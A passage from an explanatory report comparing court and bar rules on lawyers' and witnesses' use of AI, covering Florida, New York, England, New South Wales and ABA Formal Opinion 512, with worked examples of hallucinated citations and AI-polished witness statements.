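Some circuits rescinded their disclosure orders before the new statewide clause took effect. In Florida's Eighteenth Judicial Circuit, *Administrative Order No. 26-24* (2026) rescinded the order for Brevard and Seminole counties on June 1. For the next two weeks, filers there had no local certificate to sign and were subject only to the old signature rule.

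A columnist for the NY Daily Record (2026) found it surreal to see a court write down that cited authorities must exist, and asked, "Shouldn't that go without saying?" The requirement should be obvious, but Florida courts had seen nonexistent authorities cited often enough to doubt that it was. Insurance Journal's *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) counted 54 Florida cases in Charlotin's database. The clause matters more for letting the court remove local requirements than for the duty it states.

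The justices adopted the amendment before inviting comments, which they accepted until August 11. Few public reports describe the comments. The new clause still had its May 28 wording when a Florida appeals court quoted it on August 21.

### Honest mistakes

The clause on good grounds includes the qualifier about the signer's "knowledge, information, and belief," but the clause on authorities does not. The clauses on reading the document and on delay also lack it, but a signer can hardly be wrong about those matters, whereas she can be mistaken about whether a case exists or its citation is accurate. On a plain reading, a lawyer who gets either wrong has made a false representation, even if she checked carefully and believed she was right.

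The local certificates were less strict in this respect. Under Miami-Dade's January wording, the filer certified that she had reviewed and verified the citations, so a lawyer who did that but missed an error could argue that her certificate was true. Florida's statewide clause is about the result rather than the review. Rule 11 is also less strict than the statewide clause, since it asks for the signer's best knowledge after a reasonable inquiry and allows 21 days to withdraw the paper when the opponent seeks sanctions. Florida's clause has no such period for correcting an error.

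An honest mistake need not lead to a penalty, however. Under the rule, a court "may" impose sanctions, but only after notice and a hearing. If a lawyer transposed two digits in a volume number, the judge can accept a corrected page. The rule leaves that decision to the judge and does not state that a sanction requires carelessness or anything worse.

The Second District, the appeals court that quoted the clause in August, did not settle the question. Kenneth Keefe, a lawyer appealing a judgment for U.S. Bank, had filed two briefs, and the court counted 46 hallucinations in them. Most were real cases that he cited for things they did not decide. One concerned whether a houseboat qualified for the homestead exemption, a tax or creditor protection, but Keefe cited it on people who buy property in good faith. He had signed the briefs before the amendment, so the court applied the older good-grounds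 clause and held that he had violated it. Writing for the court in *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Association*, Judge Rothstein-Youakim (2026) added that the amendment had "simply made more explicit" what the rule already required.

If that is right, a lawyer could argue that the old qualifier still protects an honest mistake, because the new clause was not meant to require more. But the opinion also cites an earlier Florida decision under which even negligent rule violations may justify sanctions. Keefe had ignored a detailed order for more than a month, so the judges did not need to say how they would treat someone who had checked and missed something.

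The houseboat case shows that the meaning of "accurately cited" is also uncertain. Keefe cited the case accurately in the narrow sense that he gave its correct name, volume and page. A court could read the phrase more broadly, to require that the case support the point. If the court reads it narrowly, the clause on good grounds still applies, as it did to Keefe, but with its qualifier. A filer might then be strictly answerable for a wrong volume number but have a good-faith defense for misreading the case, which would oddly treat the wrong number as the more serious error.

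### One motion, before and after June 15

Suppose a roofing company sues a homeowner in Miami for an unpaid bill. The homeowner's lawyer has a chatbot draft the argument for a motion to dismiss, and the draft cites six cases. She reads all six and finds that they support the argument, but she overlooks that the draft attributes one to the Fourth District when the Third District decided it.

If she files on May 11, she must put Miami-Dade's statement on the motion. The roofing company will then learn that she used AI and may look harder at her citations. Her certificate is arguably true, since she did review every case. If she leaves the statement off, she breaks the order, even if she has also caught the wrong-court error. In Palm Beach she would have to name the chatbot as well, and the company could file a motion over a missing disclosure even if it found nothing wrong with her argument.

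If she files in Miami on June 1, she must use the revised certificate and certify that she has personally "read and verified the accuracy of every citation." She would not need a certificate if she had written the motion herself and used the chatbot only to tidy her sentences.

On June 15 she simply signs. Neither the judge nor the company knows about the chatbot, and the company gains nothing by accusing her of using one. But one of her six citations names the wrong court, so her representation is false on the strict reading. The company's lawyer can look up the case, find the error, and ask for sanctions. The judge would probably have her correct the citation.

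Critics of the Fifth Circuit's proposal feared side disputes over how a lawyer wrote a brief that contains no errors. The Florida rule avoids those disputes but leaves careful lawyers slightly more exposed when they make small mistakes. That seems a good tradeoff, provided judges respond to those mistakes proportionately.

It is less clear whether a judge who finds a nonexistent case in a filing may ask where it came from. Muñiz's order forbids disclosure "requirements" but does not mention questions to one filer about one citation. The rule entitles the signer to explain before any sanction, so a judge can presumably ask for the explanation. The Second District did so in January, when it told Keefe to explain how he had allowed any false citations. He replied that he had used AI as a "supplemental research tool," but the judges concluded from his briefs that it was his main or only one.

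### New York's Part 161

New York's measure began with a committee of more than 40 judges, lawyers, academics and officials. A few state judges already had their own AI rules, and in June 2025 the court system published a proposed rule for the Commercial Division, which hears large business disputes. The committee recommended against that proposal because it wanted one approach for all courts. Its own draft went out for comment in November 2025. The court system adopted the measure on March 25, 2026, effective June 1 (New York Office of Court Administration, 2026).

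Part 161, reproduced in full in the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts*, covers civil and criminal cases. Its policy is that courts should not prohibit filers from using AI to prepare papers, as long as the filers meet their existing duties. Because those duties apply with or without AI, filers "should not be required, upon submitting papers, to disclose" that they used it. The policy does not extend to evidence, where it may matter a great deal whether AI made or altered a recording.

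A judge may adopt an AI rule, and Part 161 encourages using the model rule in its appendix. The model rule warns filers that AI tools can invent citations. Filers who use these tools must "carefully review the paper and independently ensure" that none of its cases, statutes or other content is made up. By signing, the filer certifies that this review took place and that the paper contains no fabricated content.

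The review requirement in Part 161 appears only in the model rule, so it binds only filers before judges who have adopted that rule. Summaries tend to blur this limit. For example, a notice to lawyers from the New York State Unified Court System (2026) described the review as a requirement of the new rule for attorneys who use AI. Before other judges, the duty comes from older law. Under Part 130 of the court system's rules, signing a paper certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its contentions are not frivolous, and the professional conduct rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of law to a court. A lawyer who files a fake case faces consequences either way, but if the judge has not adopted the model rule, she has not certified that she carried out a particular review.

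New York's model rule is narrower than Florida's clause. Neither has a qualifier about the signer's knowledge, but the model rule concerns fabricated and fictitious material, so the Miami lawyer's mistake about the court would not violate it. The model rule also applies only to people who used AI, while Florida's clause covers everyone. A New York lawyer who copied a fake case from a colleague's old brief without using AI would be subject only to Part 130.

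New York also leaves its judges more freedom than Florida does. Its policy is that courts "should not" require disclosure, but the notice confirms that judges keep discretion to write their own rules. The committee wanted to place "outer limits" on such rules while respecting judges' independence, but Part 161 provides no way to stop a judge who departs from statewide policy by requiring disclosure.

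### The committee's reasons

The *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) of the New York courts' Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence includes the memorandum in which the committee's three chairs defended the proposal. They argued that disclosure serves "no useful purpose" because a filer who submits false material faces sanctions whether or not AI produced it, and if the filer has checked the paper and it is accurate, the use of AI is irrelevant. They added that if judges want disclosure so that they can read AI-assisted papers more skeptically, a filer who has checked the paper does not deserve that skepticism.

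The argument works well for deciding who deserves punishment but is less convincing about detection, because a judge opening a brief does not yet know whether its author checked it. If AI-drafted briefs contain more false citations than others, disclosure would help a law clerk decide which citations to look up first, even if most of the disclosed briefs turned out to be accurate. In practice, however, Canada's experience suggests that few of the people whose briefs need extra checking will disclose anything.

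The committee also worried about inconsistency. It cited the paper by Grossman and colleagues and shared their concerns about individual federal judges' orders. It considered a complete ban unworkable because software companies build AI into ordinary programs, so a person might be "excusably unaware" of using it. Disclosure rules have the same problem, since people cannot report a tool they do not know they used.

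The chairs noted that the policy applies only "upon submitting papers," so a judge who finds a suspicious citation may still ask whether AI produced it. They also wanted separate guidance for lawyers and for people without lawyers, who have fewer chances to learn about hallucinations. They saw the model rule mainly as a way to spread that knowledge. A reminder may be enough for this, as it was for Judge Johnston in Illinois, and it matters little that the rule's certificate repeats existing law.

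### The bills that would bring disclosure back

Some New York legislators, by contrast, want to require disclosure. The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill A8546* (2025), introduced by Charles Lavine, would require a separate affidavit with any civil filing drafted with the help of generative AI. The affidavit would disclose the AI use and certify that a human being had "reviewed the source material" and verified the accuracy of the generated content. The requirement would also cover appeal briefs. A second bill, *Assembly Bill 9097* (2025), would amend criminal procedure law as well.

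The affidavit has several advantages. A separate sworn statement is harder to sign without thinking than an ordinary court paper. The other side would know which papers to examine closely. The words "source material" also suggest that somebody must read the cited cases, which goes beyond the model rule's search for fabrications. Every civil litigant in the state would face the same requirement, whatever an individual judge preferred. Miami-Dade's judges defended their own disclosure orders more broadly, saying that transparency promotes accountability and public confidence.

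Paykin (2026), in *Is This AI Rule Necessary?*, written for the state bar association, argues that the bill defines generative AI too broadly for its affidavit requirement to be useful. The definition includes any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task." Paykin points out that this covers spell-checkers, translation software, programs that turn a scanned exhibit into searchable text, and the calendar on a lawyer's phone. Almost every filing would need the affidavit, so judges would learn nothing from it.

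He contrasts this with Part 161, but the two differ less in their definitions than in what those definitions require of filers. The court system's draft applied only to generative AI, while the final version covers AI in general, in terms broad enough to include many of the same everyday tools. This does little harm because the definition triggers only a duty not to file fictitious material, which nobody has a right to file anyway, whereas the bill's definition triggers paperwork.

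Paykin also finds no penalty in the bill. A lawyer who swears falsely could face a perjury charge, but one who omits the affidavit could not, so the bill would be hardest on people who try to comply. A judge might still reject a paper without its affidavit, though the bill does not provide for that. If the bill passed, its disclosure requirement would prevail over the court rule advising against disclosure.

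The legislature's website lists the bill as still in the Assembly's Judiciary Committee. An earlier version lapsed at the end of the 2023–2024 session, and this one will too unless it passes before the current session ends in December 2026.

Much of the affidavit's appeal has nothing to do with AI. The legislature could require a sworn statement with every brief that the signer has read each cited case. That would cover the same risk without having to define AI, and it would resemble the certificate the Tenth Circuit has adopted, if that certificate is given its broader reading.

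### Illinois, Connecticut and Texas

Illinois took New York's position earlier. The Illinois Supreme Court's policy, in effect since January 2025, permits AI use and advises courts not to require disclosure of it in a pleading. Some Illinois judges still kept their disclosure rules. Because the Illinois and New York policies only advise judges, they cannot produce the uniformity that Muñiz achieved with a binding order. They do allow a judge with an unusual problem, such as many AI-written petitions from one litigant, to try a different approach.

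According to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, the Connecticut judges' 2026 rule requires lawyers and self-represented litigants to independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produces. Those who do not may lose their case. Because it covers evidence, the rule is broader than New York's policy, which excludes evidence, and Florida's new clause, which covers only legal authorities. But it applies only to AI output, so enforcing it could require proof that AI produced the material, as could the narrower reading of the Tenth Circuit's rule.

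Texas has not settled on an approach. Its supreme court was due to discuss a complete ban in February 2026, the option New York's committee rejected as impractical. Meanwhile, local orders such as Denton County's still set their own definitions, much as Florida's circuits did. A statewide ban would be uniform, but it would lead to more side disputes over who had used a chatbot. California is instead considering a change to lawyers' conduct rules, which would not apply to people who represent themselves.

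### What uniformity gains and what judges no longer learn

Uniform rules are most helpful to people who appear in many courts or have little legal support. A debt-collection lawyer who files in a dozen Florida counties no longer needs a dozen certificates. A tenant fighting an eviction without a lawyer does not have to find out that her county has an AI order, work out whether it covers her phone's writing assistant, and look up the required wording. She still has to check her citations, as she did before.

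Neither state's rule binds federal judges, so a Manhattan lawyer who need not disclose using AI in state court must still disclose it to Judge Broderick in federal court.

Without disclosure, judges and opponents lose an early warning about which filings to check. Judges also lose a specific assurance to hold against a filer later, like the one Berg gave Judge Wang about her AI-assisted motion. Court administrators lose a possible way to count filings that involve AI, which would help them judge whether training or better research tools were reducing errors. Canada's count of three or four declarations in a year suggests that this last loss is small, since a count that misses nearly everyone who uses AI is worse than no count.

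Disclosure is less useful as an early warning because the people most likely to file fake cases are unwilling to disclose their use of AI. In *Ader v. Ader*, a New York case, the plaintiff's side spotted citations and quotations in the defendant's brief that looked invented. *The More Things Change, The More They Stay The Same* (Henry, 2025) recounts that the defendant's lawyer neither admitted nor denied using AI and said he had mistakenly put quotation marks around paraphrases. His brief opposing sanctions then contained more than twice as many false citations as the first. He admitted using AI only at oral argument, after initially conceding no more than "some citation errors." A disclosure rule would have required him to say whether he had used AI in the first brief, but he avoided that question even after his opponent found the errors.

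## England and New South Wales: evidence treated differently from argument

New York's AI policy covers legal papers but not evidence. Evidence is the main concern in England and in New South Wales, Australia. Lawyers in both places may use a chatbot to draft legal argument, but witnesses should give evidence in their own words. The Supreme Court of New South Wales has had binding limits on AI use since February 2025. England has only recommendations so far, and the best-known judgment behind them was about fake cases.

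### Ayinde and Al-Haroun

The High Court in London decided two cases together. In one, Frederick Ayinde was challenging the London borough of Haringey over housing, and his lawyers cited five authorities that did not exist. Regan (2025), in the legal magazine column *The insider*, wrote that there was "no accepted explanation" of where they came from. ICLR's *R (Ayinde) v Haringey London Borough Council* (2025) records that the first judge had to decide whether to make a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers personally pay costs that their own conduct has caused. He made the order.

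In the other case, Hamad Al-Haroun's side relied on 45 authorities in his claim against Qatar National Bank. Eighteen did not exist, and many of the rest did not support his points. Al-Haroun had found them with the help of AI tools, and his solicitor used them without checking. A solicitor who copies his client's research may not know that AI was involved, so a duty to disclose AI use might have achieved little, but a duty to confirm that the cases exist would have applied whoever had found them.

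On May 12, 2025, a judge referred both cases to Dame Victoria Sharp, who heads the High Court's King's Bench Division, according to the order in *Alharoun v Qatar National Bank* (2025). Sharp's hearing on May 23 focused on whether to begin contempt proceedings, according to Kingsley Napley's *Judgment handed down in "fake cases" judicial review* (2025). The firm represented Haringey Law Centre, which had acted for Ayinde.

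On June 6, 2025, Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson gave judgment in the High Court in *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank*. They concluded that Ayinde's barrister had either cited fake cases deliberately or used generative AI while denying it. Either would have justified contempt proceedings. They decided not to begin any, partly because she was so junior, but they referred her to her regulator. They also referred Al-Haroun's solicitor to his regulator.

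The judges said that when a lawyer presents false material, a court can criticize the lawyer publicly, order costs or wasted costs, strike out the case, refer the lawyer to a regulator or the police, or begin contempt proceedings.

Regulators, professional bodies and judges had already published guidance warning that chatbots invent cases. Sharp held that this guidance was not enough on its own and that more had to be done to make lawyers follow it. She called for "practical and effective measures" from the profession's leaders, such as managing partners of law firms and heads of chambers (the groups in which barristers practice). They had to ensure that everyone providing legal services understood their duties to the court when using AI. She warned that in future cases of this kind the court would ask whether they had done so.

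Sharp made supervisors answerable for what happens before a document reaches the court. She did not create a form like Judge Wang's certificate in Colorado, which everyone who drafts a filing signs. Her approach could have helped a junior barrister more than another signature would.

### The Civil Justice Council's proposals

The Civil Justice Council, a public body that advises on civil justice in England and Wales, was already considering whether lawyers needed new rules on AI. Its working group, led by the senior judge Sir Colin Birss, published an interim report in February 2026 and a final one in late October.

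The Civil Justice Council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), proposed requiring no declaration of AI use for statements of case (pleadings) or skeleton arguments (written summaries of legal argument) if each named the lawyer taking responsibility for it. One reason was that AI was becoming part of ordinary legal software, so it might soon be hard to tell when a lawyer had used it. Another was the concern that a declaration would lead to more questions for the court and more delay. The report cited Garfield Law, a firm that uses AI to produce simple court documents. The solicitors' regulator had approved the firm on condition that named solicitors remained accountable.

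According to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026), the Council reported "a high degree of alignment" among respondents in favour of relying on lawyers' existing professional duties for legal drafting. Weightmans, a law firm that responded to the consultation, told insurers in *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026) that this was welcome because many of their lawyers already used AI for research, chronologies and drafting.

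Respondents disagreed about witness statements. Some feared that AI would "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence" without anyone noticing, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI*. The working group acknowledged that many of these worries predated AI. Witnesses already sign a statement of truth and face cross-examination, so the group had to consider whether those safeguards were enough.

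In the final report, the group recommended that a witness of fact (someone who gives evidence about events rather than expert opinion) should declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the "substantive content" of their statement, as quoted in Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). A lawyer who prepares and signs a witness statement would not need to make the declaration unless giving evidence as a witness of fact. The group again rejected a declaration for pleadings and skeleton arguments.

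The group also decided not to require lawyers to name the AI tools they used, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. In its interim report, the group had worried that naming a tool might seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the software. Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, adds that parties would not need the court's permission to use AI.

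None of this is in force. The committee that writes the civil procedure rules would first have to draft a practice direction, which would also explain lawyers' existing duties and the sanctions for misusing AI.

In its February report, the group wanted the lawyer to declare, in witness statements for trial, that AI had not generated the content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. The October report has the witness make the declaration instead. This seems sensible because a witness may have used a chatbot before speaking to a solicitor. The group also stressed that its focus was on "the result of such use, not on the use itself."

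But the new wording is looser. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reported concern that "influencing" could extend to routine preparation and research. If a witness asks a chatbot what a tribunal will want to know and then writes her account in her own words, the chatbot's answer may still have influenced which events she included.

Experts would make a different declaration, because they may properly use AI in their work. If AI generated or influenced the substance of a report, the expert would have to give enough detail for the other side and the court to test it. The group cited, in its interim report, a survey of 525 expert witnesses in which 20% had used AI in that role. It also cited a Minnesota case in which an expert had drafted his report with AI and accidentally submitted false information.

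Birss would not require an expert to disclose that she used AI to search a large collection of documents, according to New Law Journal. But if she states that she has found the only important documents in the collection, he thinks her search method matters and she has to disclose it. In November 2026 a judge instructed expert witnesses to be open about their AI use, in line with the Council's recommendation (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*).

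### Practice Note SC Gen 23

Chief Justice Andrew Bell of New South Wales issued his practice note in November 2024. He was most concerned about hallucinations and made "no apologies" for expecting lawyers to cite real cases, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Not a substitute*. He amended the note on January 28, 2025, six days before it took effect. The full text appears in the NSW Government Gazette's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025).

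The note's strictest provisions concern evidence. Nobody may use generative AI to produce the content of an affidavit (a sworn written statement), a witness statement or a character reference, or to alter, embellish, strengthen, dilute or otherwise rephrase what a witness says. Each of these documents must state that generative AI was not used in these ways. Preparatory work is allowed, so a solicitor could have AI summarize the case documents before she interviews a witness. In exceptional cases, the court may let a witness use AI for an attachment to her statement.

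An expert needs the court's permission before using generative AI to draft any part of a report. The application must name the program and its version, explain the benefit, and list the documents the expert plans to give it. An expert who gets permission must identify the AI-assisted parts in the report and normally attach a record of how she used the program, such as her prompts. The note gives examples of uses that might qualify for permission, including analyzing sound or video and searching very large data sets.

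Lawyers and self-represented litigants may use AI for written submissions without permission. If they do, they must verify in the body of the document that every authority and every reference to the evidence exists, is accurate and is relevant to the case. They may not rely solely on another generative AI tool to check. The note does not require them to say "I used AI," but since only AI users have to include the verification, a reader who sees it will probably infer that they did.

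The note exempts spelling and grammar correction, transcription, translation, ordinary search engines and dedicated legal research software that uses AI to search. But its examples of generative AI include Westlaw Precision and Lexis Advance AI. A lawyer who asks a legal database's assistant a question therefore has the same difficulty as lawyers in Texas and Florida in deciding whether the tool counts as research software or generative AI.

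The January amendments seem to have relaxed the rules on confidential material. According to Lawyers Weekly, the first version prohibited all AI searches of documents under suppression orders. The current version allows them if the lawyer is satisfied that the material will stay in a controlled system, will be used only for that case and will not be used to train a model. The Supreme Court of New South Wales (2025) described some other changes as minor clarifications, including adding the word "solely" to the ban on using AI to check AI output.

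The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopted the Supreme Court's note effective February 3, 2025, and the Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* did so effective January 12, 2026. Both also adopted any future amendments, so a lawyer can follow one text in all three courts. By Lawyers, a legal publisher, reported that the court rules now include a rule on generative AI in affidavits.

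| Document | England: the Council's recommendation | New South Wales: the rule in force |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton argument or written submissions | No declaration | AI allowed, but the author must verify all references in the document |
| Statement by a witness of fact | Witness declares that AI did not generate or influence the substance | AI may not generate or rephrase the content, and the document must say it did not |
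| Statement a lawyer signs, other than as a witness of fact | No new rule | Same as any other witness statement |
| Expert report | Expert declares AI that generated or influenced the substance | Permission first, then disclosure and records |

The categories do not always match what a document contains. In *Al-Haroun*, some of the false citations appeared in witness statements by the client and his solicitor. Under the English proposal, the client could not truthfully have signed the declaration, because AI had supplied part of his statement. His solicitor had the professional duty to check the law, but might have had nothing to declare if he was only presenting the case.

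### Why a witness's own words matter

A judge can check a legal argument without trusting its author, so it makes little difference to the judge whether a barrister or a chatbot wrote it. If a skeleton argument cites a case, anyone can look up the case, and if the argument overstates what the case decided, the other side can quote the decision.

A witness's memory differs from argument because the judge usually has no independent record of it to compare with the statement. In English civil trials the written statement normally replaces the witness's main oral evidence, so the other side begins its questioning from that text. Hesitation and odd phrasing can reveal what the witness is unsure of, so editing them out can mislead the court even if every fact remains true.

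In *R v Gibson*, a criminal case from September 2026, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of an interview with a victim of knife crime. He asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible," one that would make a judge weep and lead to the highest sentence. Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, report that the statement drew on what the victim had said but read like advocacy. The sentencing judge recognized this and relied on only a few facts that she had given in the interview, including that her attacker wore a balaclava.

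The offender sought to appeal his sentence, partly because of the statement. The Court of Appeal called the officer's conduct "deplorable" but rejected that ground because the statement had not increased the sentence. A check for fabricated facts might have found nothing wrong. The problem was the officer's instructions, which would also have been improper if he had given them to a human ghostwriter.

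As Dolan and Hill point out, witnesses have always had help writing their statements. Police officers write them from interviews, and lawyers draft them and may suggest topics the witness has left out. Some lawyers go too far. In *JD Wetherspoon v Harris* in 2013, an English judge criticized statements full of argument and commentary. The assumption that witnesses otherwise write alone therefore cannot justify a stricter rule for AI.

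Treating evidence differently from argument is better justified by the differences between a solicitor and a chatbot. A solicitor owes duties to the court. In England's business courts, she must also limit a trial witness statement to what the witness told her and certify that she has followed the rules. A chatbot has no such duties and readily fills gaps with plausible detail.

AI help can, however, leave a better record than human help. In a rape trial in Lewes, the only prosecution witness had used AI to prepare for cross-examination. The witness's phone contained practice questions with suggested answers. The trial judge treated this as coaching and stopped the case, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision, Legal Futures reported. Coaching normally happens in private, but here the jury could see what the AI had suggested. The witness had also given their main account in a recorded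 interview long before using AI. The court still said that witnesses should be "firmly discouraged" from preparing with AI.

The New South Wales note requires experts to keep such a record but does not require it of ordinary witnesses, who may not use AI on their statements at all. A duty to keep the first draft and any chatbot conversation would be useful in either jurisdiction. In a dispute, the court could then compare the versions rather than rely on the witness's account of what had changed.

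### A chatbot polishes a statement

Suppose a warehouse worker gives evidence about an accident. She writes: "I think the forklift was going quite fast. I heard a bang, turned round and saw him on the floor." She asks a chatbot to make this sound more professional. It produces: "The forklift was travelling at excessive speed when it struck my colleague."

The new sentence may be true, but it is no longer her evidence, because she was unsure about the speed and did not see the collision. The employer's barrister would read the original and ask which way she was facing, but would see no reason to ask after reading the polished version. She breaks the New South Wales rule by using the polished version, and under the English proposal she could not truthfully sign the declaration.

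A lighter edit is harder to judge. Suppose the chatbot writes, "I believe the forklift was moving quite quickly. I heard the impact, turned and saw him on the floor." This preserves her doubt and the fact that she only heard the collision. New South Wales prohibits this edit too, because the chatbot rephrased her evidence. In England, she could argue that AI changed the wording but not the substance. However, the working group's stated aim was for witnesses to give evidence "in their own words," and these are not quite hers. Because the group's recommended test covers less than its stated aim, a cautious solicitor would go back to the first draft.

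The New South Wales exemption for translation produces an odd result. The worker could write her account in Vietnamese and have software translate it into English, replacing every word, but she could not have the same software smooth the sentences of an account she wrote in imperfect English. One reason to allow translation is that the court cannot use the Vietnamese version and can have someone check the English against it. But the court could also have a polished statement checked against her first draft, if she had to keep the draft. Canada's Federal Court, unlike New South Wales, expects a declaration when AI translates a document.

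The stricter rule is a small burden for a witness with a solicitor, who can interview her and write a clear statement from the notes. A witness without a solicitor loses the cheapest help available. That seems justified for the first edit, where the chatbot changed what she claimed to know, but it is much harder to justify for the second.

If the solicitor's skeleton argument said that the driver was "arguably negligent" and a chatbot changed this to "plainly negligent," nobody would need a declaration, because the judge would read the evidence and the cases and decide whether the stronger word was justified.

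### Who is involved in the British cases

Matthew Lee, an English barrister, has collected 100 British incidents involving false citations or other suspected AI errors. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), he recalls that he knew of only two or three in February 2025. By his provisional count, 64% of the entries involve self-represented litigants, including companies without lawyers and lawyers representing themselves. Another 18% involve lawyers or their teams, and the remaining 18% are mixed, unclear or involve someone else.

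Lee warns that the collection contains suspected and disputed errors as well as confirmed ones, and that an entry does not prove that anyone used AI or behaved dishonestly. The percentages also do not show that self-represented litigants make more errors than lawyers, because he does not know how many documents each group filed.

Even so, the collection suggests that the Council's main recommendations would address only a small part of the problem with false citations. For legal argument, the Council relies on lawyers' professional duties, which do not bind people who represent themselves. The working group's terms of reference did not cover these litigants' use of AI, though the group asked for urgent work on guidance for them. Its interim report noted that requiring a declaration could alert judges to possible errors in their documents, but that some would ignore the requirement. For now,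 guidance for judges in England and Wales suggests asking self-represented litigants whether they used AI, and what checks they made, when a document looks like a chatbot wrote it. The New South Wales note already applies to self-represented litigants and requires them to verify citations.

The civil procedure rules that the Council wants to amend apply mainly in the High Court, the County Court and the civil side of the Court of Appeal, which account for at most 23 of the 100 entries in Lee's collection. Lee attributes 24% of his entries to the Employment Tribunal, 21% to the First-tier Tribunal and 16% to the Upper Tribunal, which all have their own procedural rules. The tribunals would have to adopt similar rules before most of the people in the collection were affected.

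## Bar associations: ethics opinions, conduct rules and discipline

For legal argument, England's Civil Justice Council would rely on lawyers' existing professional duties. In the United States, those duties come from rules of professional conduct that each state's highest court adopts. Most states base their rules on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary association that does not license lawyers. The ABA's ethics committee publishes opinions on how the Model Rules apply to new situations. It issued Formal Opinion 512, on generative AI, on July 29, 2024. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* lists California, Florida, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania among the states whose bar regulators have issued their own opinions or guidance.

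Formal Opinion 512 is advisory. A state disciplinary body may find it persuasive but must apply its own state's rules, whose wording can differ from the ABA's.

### What Formal Opinion 512 asks of lawyers

To be competent, a lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what her tool can and cannot do, but she does not have to be a technical expert. How much she must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who wants software to summarize hundreds of contracts can first test it on a small batch that she reads herself. If those summaries are accurate, she does not necessarily have to read the remaining contracts.

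The duty of candor gives lawyers less room to check only a sample of the AI's output in court papers. Before filing, the lawyer must review the AI's citations and analysis, correct misstatements of law or fact, add any controlling authority that the AI missed, and remove misleading arguments. Even a brief that cites only genuine cases may need work if the chatbot left out a binding decision that goes the other way. Most certificates that judges require do not mention omissions.

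To protect confidentiality, the lawyer has to find out who could see a client's information before she enters it into an AI tool, either by reading the tool's terms of use and privacy policy or by consulting someone who understands them. The committee was most concerned about self-learning tools, which train on what users enter and might reveal one client's information in an answer to someone else, possibly a colleague in the same firm who represents a competitor. The lawyer therefore needs the client's informed consent before entering the information into such a tool, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. She has to explain why she wants to use the tool, what information she would enter, how others might use it against the client, and what the client would gain.

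Lawyers who manage a firm must set a clear policy on AI use, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that lawyers and other staff follow it. In practice, this means training people and checking how outside vendors handle the firm's data.

A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for the time she spends. If she takes 15 minutes to give a chatbot the facts for a pleading, she can bill those 15 minutes and the time she spends reviewing the draft, but not the hours she would have needed to write it herself. A flat fee may become unreasonable if AI makes the work much faster. A lawyer generally cannot charge a client for learning to use an AI tool unless the client asked her to use that tool.

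### Telling the client and telling the court

Besides the consent rule for confidential information, the committee required lawyers to tell a client about AI use if the client asks, if the engagement agreement requires it, if the AI use affects the basis or reasonableness of the fee, or if AI output will influence a significant decision in the case. In other situations, whether a lawyer must tell the client depends on the circumstances, such as the client's expectations and the sensitivity of the work. For disclosure to courts, the committee told lawyers to check each court's rules.

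The table compares Formal Opinion 512 with the Northern District of Texas's disclosure rule for briefs. A lawyer can be required to make the disclosure covered by one but not the other.

| Use of AI | Tell the client? | Tell the court? |
|---|---|---|
| A self-learning chatbot summarizes the client's medical records before a meeting | Yes, and get consent first | No, if the summary plays no part in a brief |
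| A chatbot drafts a purely legal argument for a brief, using no client information | Usually not, unless the client asks | Yes, on the first page |
| The lawyer relies on an AI estimate of the likely verdict to recommend a settlement | Yes | No, because nothing is filed |

The duties to disclose AI use to clients and to courts differ because they protect different people. A client needs to know before the lawyer acts, so that she can refuse to have her medical records entered into a chatbot, negotiate a lower fee or ask for a second opinion on the settlement. A judge does not make those decisions and mainly needs to know whether the brief is accurate. Judge Wang's second sample certificate in Colorado combines the two duties by including a statement to the court that the client consented to the AI use.

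### How state opinions differ

The opinions differ most clearly on consent. The Florida Bar's Opinion 24-1, from January 2024, recommends that lawyers get the client's informed consent before using an outside company's AI program if doing so would disclose confidential information. The New York City Bar Association's Formal Opinion 2024-5, from August 2024, forbids lawyers to enter confidential information into a system that will share it with third parties unless the client consents. Lawyers do not need consent if they anonymize the information so that nothing confidential is shared.

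If a firm builds a tool that learns from its clients' files and that nobody outside the firm can use, it needs consent under the ABA's reasoning, because the tool could reveal one client's secrets to lawyers working for another. The firm would probably not need consent under Florida's or New York City's opinions, which concentrate on disclosure to outsiders. The ABA's approach seems better for a large firm, where colleagues may represent competitors, but it adds little for a lawyer who practices alone.

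Florida's opinion also covers law firm chatbots, which most court rules do not. A chatbot that talks to prospective clients on a firm's website must identify itself as an AI program and not a lawyer or employee of the firm. Kentucky's Opinion E-457 says lawyers need not tell clients about routine AI research unless they outsource the work, charge the client for the tool or are subject to a court rule that requires disclosure.

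States also disagree about fees. Virginia's Legal Ethics Opinion 1901 treats time as only one factor in a reasonable fixed fee, so a lawyer who works faster with AI may still be able to charge the same amount. The New York State Bar Association has told lawyers not to bill for time that AI saved them or for time spent learning a new tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*.

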